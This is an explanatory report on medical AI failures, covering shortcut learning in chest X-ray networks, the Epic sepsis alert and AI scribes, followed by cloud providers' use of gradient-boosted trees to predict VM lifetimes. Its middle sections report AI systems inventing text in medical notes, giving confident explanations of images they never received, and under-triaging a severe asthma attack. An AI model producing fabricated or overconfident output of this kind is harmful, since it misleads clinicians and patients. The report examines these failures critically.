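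Some shortcuts are real biological features. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* reports a study of more than 8,000 patient samples across four cancer types. A model meant to detect mutations in the BRAF gene may instead detect microsatellite instability, a different genetic abnormality that often occurs in the same tumours. Its prediction is then unreliable when a patient has one abnormality without the other.

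### Two reasons a good test score can mislead

A network can perform well on average but fail on the patients who most need help. For example, doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, by inserting a drain, which is much easier to detect on an X-ray than the thin edge of the lung. Suppose 80 of 100 pneumothorax patients in a test set already have drains, and a network detects 76 of them but only 8 of the 20 untreated patients. Its sensitivity is 84% overall but only 40% for the untreated patients, whose doctors do not yet know about the problem.

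Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, credit Oakden-Rayner and colleagues with showing in 2020 that good average performance can hide failures on particular groups of patients, a problem called hidden stratification. DeGrave reports that tests on separate groups of patients showed that pneumothorax networks did rely on the chest drains used to treat the condition. Testing at another hospital may not expose this, because doctors use drains everywhere. Zech and colleagues warned that a network that exploits common medical practice may perform well at many hospitals and still be of little use to an emergency department.

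Two networks with equal test scores can also perform differently at another hospital. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification, meaning that the training data do not determine which of many possible solutions the network will learn. If every positive X-ray has both a cloudy lung and a particular marker, a network that relies mostly on the lung and one that relies mostly on the marker will get the same score. The random starting weights can determine which one training produces, and the developer cannot tell from the test which one it is.

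The COVID-19 experiments show how much networks built in the same way can differ on unfamiliar data. DeGrave gives each AUC as an average over such networks, with a standard deviation. The standard deviations were 0.006 and 0.003 on familiar data, and 0.04 and 0.05 on unfamiliar data. Part of this contrast arises because scores close to the maximum of 1 have little room to vary. Even so, networks that scored almost the same on familiar data scored differently on unfamiliar data. Published papers usually give instructions for building a model but don't supply the model, and DeGrave told Physics World, for *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that one set of instructions could produce a whole range of models.

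### Do current models still fail?

Recent tests suggest that performance now drops less consistently at new hospitals. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network used the DenseNet-121 design from the earlier studies, and the other was a vision transformer, a newer design. The DenseNet's average AUC fell only slightly at Stanford, from 0.857 to 0.824. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, while a program had extracted NIH's labels from written reports.

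The alarm thresholds transferred much less well. At the threshold chosen on NIH data, the DenseNet's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% at NIH to under 1% at Stanford, where it detected one of 121 cases. The transformer detected none. Sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 41% to 14%. Some sensitivities rose, including the transformer's for partial lung collapse, which went from 50% to 70%.

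A network can stop flagging ill patients at a new hospital while its AUC stays high, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose ill patients at the first hospital score about 0.6, healthy ones score about 0.3, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. If a different machine at the second hospital lowers every score by 0.2, the ill patients still rank above the healthy ones but no longer set off the alarm. A hospital that checked only the AUC would conclude that the network still worked.

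Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heat maps could help detect individual errors. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to a warning system that used the network's confidence. It never raised the system's AUC by more than 0.011. Confidence was more useful, though still limited. In Hanoi, 57% of the DenseNet's alarms were false, and keeping only the more confident half reduced that to 42%.

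Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in sentences, have failed in a different way. Kale and Bajwa tested five freely available models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about NIH chest X-rays. Two of the models missed all 432 cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), while two others detected 38% and 67% of them. The two that missed every case produced confident explanations that the lungs were fully expanded. They also missed all 432 cases in another dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung. A version of one of these models with ten times as many weights detected only 4% of the NIH cases.

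Average accuracy only partly hid these failures, despite what the study's title suggests. The two models averaged 53% and 52% on a test where guessing would score 50%, so their averages already showed a problem. The best model's average hid more. It averaged 70% and detected 95% of partly collapsed lungs, but it also raised a false alarm on 68% of the X-rays without that condition. These were fairly small models, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

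In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Microsoft Research tested six of that year's leading commercial models, including GPT-5, and found that high scores on medical image benchmarks hid shortcuts. In one example, a model still gave the right answer after the researchers had removed the image and shuffled the choices. In another, a model produced a visual explanation for an image it had not received. Companies have since released newer models, so these results no longer measure the best available systems. But they show that a model can answer questions on such benchmarks correctly without using the image, which makes newer models' high scores hard to interpret too.

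Other networks lose little accuracy in new hospitals. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes Inspectra CXR, Thai chest X-ray software trained on 874,858 images from Siriraj Hospital. Its average AUC was 0.994 at Siriraj and 0.970 across 13 hospitals, a far smaller drop than those in the COVID-19 studies. However, its developers did the testing themselves, and a badly placed threshold or a shortcut common to all the hospitals would not show up in an average AUC. The developers recommend the software as a second reader, with radiologists confirming its findings.

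### What developers and hospitals can do

Collecting images from more hospitals helps if an image's source does not reveal the diagnosis. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. The 2018 pneumonia experiment supports this, since the network trained on data with the same share of pneumonia cases from each hospital did as well at Indiana as on new images from the hospitals it was trained on. Using more than one hospital may help even without this balance. Of the three original networks, the one trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai images scored highest at Indiana, although with 39 pneumonia cases there, the difference could be chance.

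More accurate labels and less biased data can reduce shortcut learning, but adding images does not always do so, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. Developers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before using it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one type of clue. These networks showed that image sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but they detected no such clues in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, came from the Spanish project that had supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset. Positive images from a reliable collection can therefore still create shortcuts when a developer combines them with negative images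 from another source.

If developers know about a shortcut, they can train the network to avoid it. Janizek and colleagues did this for the direction of the X-ray beam in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020). The beam usually passes from back to front when a patient can stand, and from front to back when the patient is in bed, so the direction is a clue to how ill the patient is. They trained a second network to predict the direction from the first network's output, and adjusted the first network's weights both to improve its pneumonia predictions and to make the second network's predictions worse. The first network then did better at an outside hospital than one trained in the ordinary way.

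This method requires someone to identify the shortcut and label it in the training images. It also fails when the shortcut and the disease always occur together, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, because removing every trace of one would remove the other. Even when a shortcut is successfully blocked, the network may switch to another, as happened each time in the knee study.

External validation, which tests a network on scans from another hospital, can reveal shortcuts that work only at the first hospital but can miss those that work at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on images from a new source. If men are more likely to have the disease at both hospitals, a network that guesses from sex will do better than chance at both. The researchers therefore recommend checking which features a network uses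 as well as how well it scores.

The most direct safeguard is for each hospital to test the network on its own patients, ideally with separate results for each disease and for important groups such as untreated patients. The hospital can then reset a threshold that no longer works. Resetting the threshold should correct much of the problem at Stanford, where the network still ranked patients well, but it cannot fix a network that ranks them badly. Testing also takes many labelled cases. With only 39 pneumonia cases at Indiana, the NIH network's AUC could have been anywhere from 0.64 to 0.81. A test on stored images also misses problems that arise when staff start to use the software, and several tools later failed in clinics.

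Hospitals also need to repeat the test, because patients and practices change. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 network on X-rays that one institution had collected up to February 2021. The network's AUC was 0.76 on test images from that dataset, but 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that continued until January 2022.

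## What went wrong when medical AI reached patients?

Medical AI has failed in use for several reasons. In Thailand, an accurate eye-screening network rejected many photographs that nurses took in ordinary clinics. An American sepsis alert, which used a simple statistical model and not a neural network, missed two-thirds of cases at one hospital. Speech-recognition software has transcribed sentences that nobody spoke. In a test with fictional patients, a chatbot advised people with a dangerous asthma attack to see a doctor in a day or two. Injury reports about a surgical navigation system rose after its maker added machine learning, but nobody has established whether the new software caused the increase.

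### An eye-screening network in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if doctors find the damage too late. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses in its screening programme photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, and patients could wait weeks for the result. Google developed a deep neural network that could grade a photograph while the patient was still at the clinic.

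Early tests were promising. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the network on 25,326 photographs from the Thai programme. The network detected 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the human graders, and its specificity was only slightly lower, at 96% against 98%. The test included only photographs clear enough to grade, so it could not measure how often the network would reject a photograph.

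Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. The network rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs it received in the first six months. Google had designed it to reject images too dark or blurred to grade reliably, which is safer than guessing. But retinal photographs come out best in a dark room, where the pupil widens, and most of the clinics had no room the nurses could darken. If rejections were random, a patient with one photograph of each eye would have a 38% chance (1 − 0.79²) of at least one rejection.

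Under the study's original rules, a nurse had to refer a patient with a rejected photograph to a specialist, often at a distant hospital, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the image. Most nurses felt able to tell whether a photograph showed the disease, though Beede and colleagues found that their skill varied. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the extra trip to be a hardship. Slow internet connections also caused delays, since the neural network ran on remote computers. Some photographs took more than a minute to upload. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

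Google's staff had led the research, and the company did not dispute the findings. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the researchers changed the rules so that eye specialists would review a rejected photograph and the patient's records before deciding whether a trip was necessary. In NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, Beede recommended that developers test such systems in real clinics before deploying them widely.

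The network itself performed well in a larger Thai study, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and partly overlapped with the clinic visits. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports results for 7,651 patients. The network detected sight-threatening disease with an accuracy of 94.7% and a sensitivity of 91%, compared with a sensitivity of 85% for the specialists who re-read the images. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, some only because the network could not grade their photographs or because their eyesight was poor. The study is good evidence that the network was accurate, but it does not show how patients would fare without the specialists, who re-read every image as a safety measure.

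### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to American hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which is trained to keep its weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns.

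Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model in a fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

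Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, about 7%. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so 88% of the alerts were false alarms. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, which means its sensitivity was 33%. It also found few cases that doctors had overlooked, since only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not already received timely antibiotics.

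Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under the company's definition but considered that definition too imprecise to help hospitals or patients.

The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect a serious infection, so a model's score can rise after the order and appear to predict sepsis that the doctor had already recognised. The Michigan researchers discarded scores that came too late to help. As with the asthma patients in the pneumonia records, the data reflected both the patients' illness and how doctors had responded to it.

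Epic disputed the study's conclusions, objecting that the researchers had not done the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the alert, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a different alert threshold would not have changed the AUC. Michigan's result was not typical of every hospital. Outside tests of the model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

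In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, made of gradient-boosted trees, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, with the threshold at each site set so that the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases.

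| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees |
| AUC across the four sites | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, but most of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to detect 60% of cases varied between hospitals, from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. As with the chest X-ray networks, hospitals could not safely copy one another's thresholds.

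These results also leave out some of the sickest patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to staff. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. These figures make the model look better than it is, because 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home. Very few of them had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below the patients who did. On the definition that Epic had used to train the model, the AUC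 was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department, for whom the alert matters more.

Epic's case therefore shows the danger of using any model without independent testing. Habib, Lin and Grant made this point in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (2021) when the Michigan results appeared. The case is not evidence against deep networks. Wong and colleagues note that the second version of Epic's model generally scored lower than some other advanced sepsis models, including COMPOSER, which uses deep learning. Some hospitals have been slow to respond to the evidence, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original version in August 2025.

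### A surgical navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021, after selling it for about three years. The company promised simpler planning and real-time feedback during surgery, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*.

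Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

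This is an increase from fewer than 3 reports a year to about 25. To find out whether the operations became more dangerous, researchers would need to know how many there were:

injury rate = operations in which the patient was injured / all operations with the system

Reuters did not report the number of operations. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports could have risen this much without each patient's risk changing. The FDA also warns that such reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they are not enough on their own to establish the cause.

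It is also unclear whether the machine learning contributed to the errors. Acclarent said that the machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the injury reports allege that the system showed instruments in the wrong place, which is a separate function. A fault in the new software could have affected both functions, but the reports do not establish this. It is also uncertain whether the software contained a deep neural network, since "machine learning" includes much simpler models.

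The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that at least one version of the software displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong position. The FDA attributed this to a change in software design and did not mention machine learning. The recall began in September 2023, after the two operations that led to lawsuits. In both operations, surgeons used a balloon to widen the sinus opening.

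Erin Ralph had one of these operations in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough had the other in May 2023. Both had strokes, and both allege in Texas lawsuits that the system's AI contributed to their injuries. Ralph claims that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, Marc Dean, who also operated on Fernihough. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool and accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. She also claims that Dean had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these allegations. Dean received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024. His lawyer said he could not comment.

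Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists a January 2025 motion in which Ralph asked the court to make Dean provide evidence. Both lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published its report.

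Reuters also examined reports about Medtronic's implantable heart monitor, which the company says does use deep learning. At least 16 reports claimed that the monitor had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and said that the device had missed only one such event, that some of the other incidents involved problems with displaying data, and that no patient was harmed. The company declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each incident.

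### Invented words in medical records

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the patient's notes. Some of these programs use Whisper, OpenAI's neural network for transcribing speech. Whisper generates a transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the audio and the preceding text. It can therefore produce a fluent sentence when the recording contains only silence or noise.

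*Careless Whisper* (2024) tested Whisper on 13,140 short recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection about aphasia, which is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcripts, or roughly 180, contained invented text, and nearly 40% of the inventions were harmful or concerning. Whisper invents text more often when a recording has long pauses, so people who struggle to speak may face a higher risk. The recordings were of research interviews, not medical consultations, so the 1.4% rate may not apply to a doctor's office.

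A later version of Whisper had a similar weakness. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the model produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. The text included typical subtitle phrases and repeated acknowledgements. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", but Fortune (2024) reported that medical centres were rushing to adopt tools that used it.

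In an audit in Ontario, Canada, government staff played two simulated consultations to each of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase. All 20 made at least one error, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 9 invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.

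A wrong drug in the notes may be more dangerous than an obviously strange sentence, because a doctor checking them can easily overlook it. But two conversations are too few to estimate how often each product makes such errors. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the tests covered products available up to summer 2025, and companies may have improved them since. Ontario's responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred in testing and not during real appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. This is a fair point about harm, since the audit did not identify injured patients, but the province still approved the products despite these errors.

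### Chatbots that advise patients

A doctor can correct an AI scribe's notes, but a patient who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital may have nobody to check the answer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. It said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbot within days of its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without details such as laboratory results, and varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the chatbot. This produced 960 answers. Three doctors had decided how urgently each patient needed care. Half of the scenarios had only one correct level of urgency,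 and the chatbot answered those as follows.

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Correct answers | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 35% | 65% | Not possible |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 48% | Not possible | 52% |

The 52% that news reports concentrated on represents 33 errors in 64 answers about only two emergencies. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, accounted for the other five. In the asthma scenario, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The version with test results showed low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, a sign that the patient's breathing might soon fail. The chatbot treated the patient's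 ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

After reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four with more obvious symptoms, including a stroke and bacterial meningitis. The chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about these four. Across all six emergencies, its advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. That figure also depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither percentage reliably estimates how often the chatbot would fail real patients. The asthma error is still serious because the chatbot repeated it in most versions of the scenario.

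The researchers also tested ChatGPT on scenarios about suicidal thoughts. It displayed its message directing users to crisis support in only 41 of 224 answers. One scenario described a patient who had identified a method of suicide. The message appeared in all 16 answers when the description contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also contained test results that had no bearing on the patient's need for crisis support.

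OpenAI said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model, according to Pulse. Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* reported that OpenAI also said the chatbot was designed for follow-up questions and was still available to only a limited number of users. Each prompt in the test did tell the chatbot to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked for more information. In the published peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that real patients often give incomplete information, so the chatbot would probably do no better in practice. Follow-up questions could help fill in missing information, but this test could not show whether they would.

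Bean, Payne and colleagues studied real conversations in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read a description of a medical problem and decided what to do, using either a general chatbot or, in the control group, whatever means they would normally use. When given the descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots named one less than 35% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 45% of the time, both no better than the control group.

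The trial used models older than ChatGPT Health, and its participants were not ill. But it shows that a chatbot's score on complete, well-written descriptions can greatly overstate how much it helps people. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on both studies, Ranji argues that the decisive test for such tools will be how they perform in real triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

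### Model error, workplace mismatch and missing validation

The failures fall into three groups, and several of the products belong in more than one.

| Product | Model error | Mismatch with the workplace | Missing validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai eye screening | Not the main problem | Bright rooms, slow connections and distant hospitals | The 2019 test left out photographs too poor to grade |
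| Epic's original sepsis alert | Missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan | Frequent false alarms, and few cases that doctors had missed | Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before the Michigan test |
| TruDi | Unproven | Unknown | No public comparison of injury rates before and after the change |
| Whisper and AI scribes | Invented text and wrong drugs | Medical use of Whisper despite OpenAI's warning | Ontario approved scribes that made errors in its tests |
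| ChatGPT Health | Underestimated a severe asthma attack | Patients may describe symptoms poorly | The first independent test came after the launch |

Each group needs a different remedy. Developers can reduce model errors with better data or a better model, but a more accurate network would not have solved the Thai clinics' problems with bright rooms and distant hospitals. Independent testing can reveal a problem before patients depend on the product, though it does not fix it.

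Which problems a hospital finds depends on how it tests a model. A hospital can run a model silently, as Mass General Brigham did, and compare its scores with patients' outcomes before staff see any scores. Such a test would have exposed the low sensitivity of Epic's original alert and shown how many photographs the Thai network rejected. It would not have revealed that nurses would discourage patients from taking part, because nurses did so only when a rejection meant a trip to a distant hospital.

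## Why did cloud providers use simpler models to manage their servers?

Microsoft and Google both use gradient-boosted trees to predict how long their customers' virtual machines will run. In Google's tests, the trees were more accurate than a neural network, and Google's engineers also wanted a model they could explain. Microsoft's engineers warned that neural networks are hard to debug when they go wrong, but still planned to adopt deep networks. Some forecasts hardly need machine learning, because a server's load changes so little in five minutes that the latest reading is a good guide to the next one. Both companies also limited the damage a wrong prediction could do, which makes sense with any kind of model.

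### What the predictions are for

When a customer asks for a VM, a program called a scheduler chooses a physical server for it. Google's scheduler, Borg, lists the servers with enough free processor cores, memory and storage, scores each one and picks the best. Google wants some servers packed tightly and others empty. It can use an empty server for a VM that needs the whole machine, install a security update there without interrupting anyone, or switch it to a low-power mode.

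A server becomes empty only when its last VM stops, so it helps to know how long each VM will run. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Google's scheduler, reports that 88% of the company's VMs run for less than an hour. The other 12% account for 98% of the processor capacity that customers occupy. If the scheduler puts one of these longer-running VMs among short-lived ones, that VM can keep the server occupied for months.

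Small errors add up quickly. Suppose that 1% of the VMs that a model labels short-lived will really run for months, and that over time the scheduler places 70 supposedly short-lived VMs on one server. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 70 is long-lived is:

1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 0.505

A model that is right 99% of the time would therefore leave about half of such servers blocked. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would cut that share to about 7%, but it would be 18% for servers that received 200 VMs.

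A VM that stops much earlier than predicted does less harm, because the scheduler can fill the gap with another VM. A provider can clear a blocked server by live migration, which moves a running VM to another server. This usually interrupts the VM for only a few seconds, but it uses capacity on both servers during the move.

Providers also predict load, meaning how much of a server's processor, memory or network capacity its VMs will use. Customers tend to rent more than they need, so a provider can promise more processor cores than a server has, a practice called oversubscription. If too many VMs are busy at once, they compete for the same cores and slow down.

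A mistake about one virtual machine is far less serious than sending home a pneumonia patient who needs intensive care. But by March 2019, programs in Microsoft's Azure cloud were requesting about 1.5 billion predictions a day, so a fault in the model could affect many customers before anyone noticed.

### How Microsoft's Resource Central works

*Resource Central* (Cortez, Bonde and colleagues, 2017) found that the past behaviour of virtual machines (VMs) on Microsoft's Azure cloud accurately predicted their future behaviour. For example, a customer whose earlier VMs used little processor time will probably start more VMs that do the same. Microsoft built a system, also named Resource Central, that uses this history to make predictions.

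Resource Central trains its models separately from the programs that manage the servers. It collects measurements from VMs and servers, cleans them and summarises each customer's history. Once a day it trains new models, tests them and publishes them to a storage system. The measurements are mostly low-level, such as processor use, because Microsoft usually cannot see how well a customer's software is running.

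To get a prediction, the scheduler sends a separate service details such as the customer's identity and the type of VM. The service looks up the customer's history, runs the model and returns a range, such as processor use between 25% and 49%, with a confidence score. Microsoft found that predicting a range was more accurate, because a few exceptionally large deployments distorted the models that predicted an exact value.

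The program that requests a prediction can ignore it if the confidence score is low, and can continue without one if Resource Central is slow, unavailable or apparently faulty. A server manager without a usable prediction can apply its ordinary rules, whereas patients at the Thai eye clinics had to travel to a distant hospital when the network could not grade their images.

The scheduler follows those rules in any case. For example, a rule might assign VMs with short expected lifetimes to a particular group of servers. The model predicts the lifetime, while engineers write the rule and can read it. If the scheduler makes a bad choice, they can check separately whether the prediction was wrong or the rule was badly designed.

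Microsoft could instead have trained a model to choose the action itself, such as which VM to move. Its engineers thought such a model may adapt better to changing conditions than general rules do. It may also be the only practical option when a server must react very quickly and nobody can collect labelled examples. But a model often learns to choose actions by trial and error, so bad actions must do little harm. The engineers also thought that predictions were less likely to cause harmful feedback, in which a model's actions change the conditions it then responds to. Several programs can share one prediction of a VM's lifetime, but each would need its own model to choose actions.

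### How accurate were Microsoft's trees?

The engineers trained Resource Central's models on three weeks of data covering all the VMs in Azure and tested them on the fourth week. The models predicted things such as a VM's lifetime, its average processor use, the size of a customer's deployment and how long a live migration would interrupt a VM. The engineers compared the trees with logistic regression and two simple rules based on the customer's history.

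| Method | Correct predictions, from the worst to the best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 74% to 87% |
| Logistic regression | 62% to 80% |
| Repeat what the customer's latest VMs did | 54% to 81% |
| Repeat what the customer's VMs have done most often | 42% to 78% |

The trees were least accurate on lifetimes, at 74%. When the engineers discarded predictions with confidence below 60%, between 84% and 90% of the remaining predictions were correct, depending on the behaviour being predicted. The confidence score was therefore useful for deciding when to trust the model.

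This is good evidence for choosing trees over logistic regression, but the comparison included no neural network. The engineers presented trees as examples that worked well in practice and did not claim they were the best possible model.

Between October 2018 and March 2019, Resource Central's predictions helped Microsoft choose tens of thousands of VMs to move. Moving them freed space in more than 200 clusters, or groups of servers, that would otherwise have been too full to accept new VMs. In an earlier simulation, a scheduler that used predicted load to oversubscribe servers ran out of physical capacity one-sixth as often as one that oversubscribed without predictions.

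The engineers were cautious about neural networks because a model that suddenly starts making bad predictions can be hard to repair. Retraining it on newer data may not help if one of its inputs has changed meaning or disappeared. Someone then has to find the faulty input, which the engineers considered difficult with a neural network, especially one built tightly into the program that acts on its output. They wanted more research on debugging before such methods became common in public clouds.

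They were, however, already experimenting with deep neural networks and planned to start using them in Resource Central's next version. Microsoft was still using gradient-boosted trees to predict VM lifetimes in 2023, according to Ling and colleagues, though it may have used deep networks for Azure's other predictions.

### How Azure used lifetime predictions

By then, Microsoft's engineers had developed a version of Azure's scheduler that requests a lifetime prediction while placing a VM, as described in *Virtual Machine Allocation with Lifetime Predictions* (Barbalho, Kovaleski and colleagues, 2023). They designed ways to use the predictions and proved mathematically that these methods could tolerate errors.

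The most ambitious method sorted VMs into classes, each covering lifetimes up to twice as long as the class before. It tried to put VMs of the same class on the same server so that they would all stop at about the same time. With perfect predictions, this method packed the servers best, but its advantage shrank rapidly as the predictions became less accurate. According to Ling and colleagues, Microsoft therefore deployed a more cautious method. It keeps the scheduler's usual preference for the server where a VM fits most tightly, and uses the predicted lifetime only to adjust how finely it distinguishes one fit from another. This method could not save as much capacity as the ambitious one, but it lost less capacity when the model was wrong. In production, it packed the servers in use about 2% more densely.

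Microsoft chose resilience over the best possible result when it decided how the scheduler would use predictions. This choice would have made just as much sense if a neural network had made the predictions.

### Google's LAVA

Google's engineers dealt with the same problem by having the scheduler update its prediction of a VM's remaining lifetime while the VM is running, because the time it has already run helps predict how much longer it will run. Azure's method predicted the lifetime only once, when the VM started.

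An invented example shows why. Suppose that of 100 similar VMs, 90 run for one hour and 10 run for a week, or 168 hours. Their average lifetime is 17.7 hours, which describes none of them. After two hours, all the short-lived VMs have stopped, so any VM that is still running should last another 166 hours. In mathematical terms, the model estimates:

E(remaining lifetime | time already run)

A VM's expected remaining lifetime is the average remaining lifetime of VMs that have already run for as long. To train the trees to estimate it, the engineers turned each VM in the training data into several examples, taken at different points in its life, and added the time already run as an input. In one group of Google's VMs, the expected lifetime at the start was 0.2 days, but for those that had run for a week, the expected remaining lifetime was 10 days.

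Google tested several types of model before choosing trees. The appendix to *LAVA* compares how well each one identified VMs that would run for more than seven days. It also gives each model's concordance index, the share of pairs of VMs that the model puts in the right order of lifetime. Like the AUC, the index is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

| Model | Concordance index | Flagged VMs that were long-lived | Long-lived VMs that the model found |
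|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.84 | 99% | 70% |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 99% | 58% |
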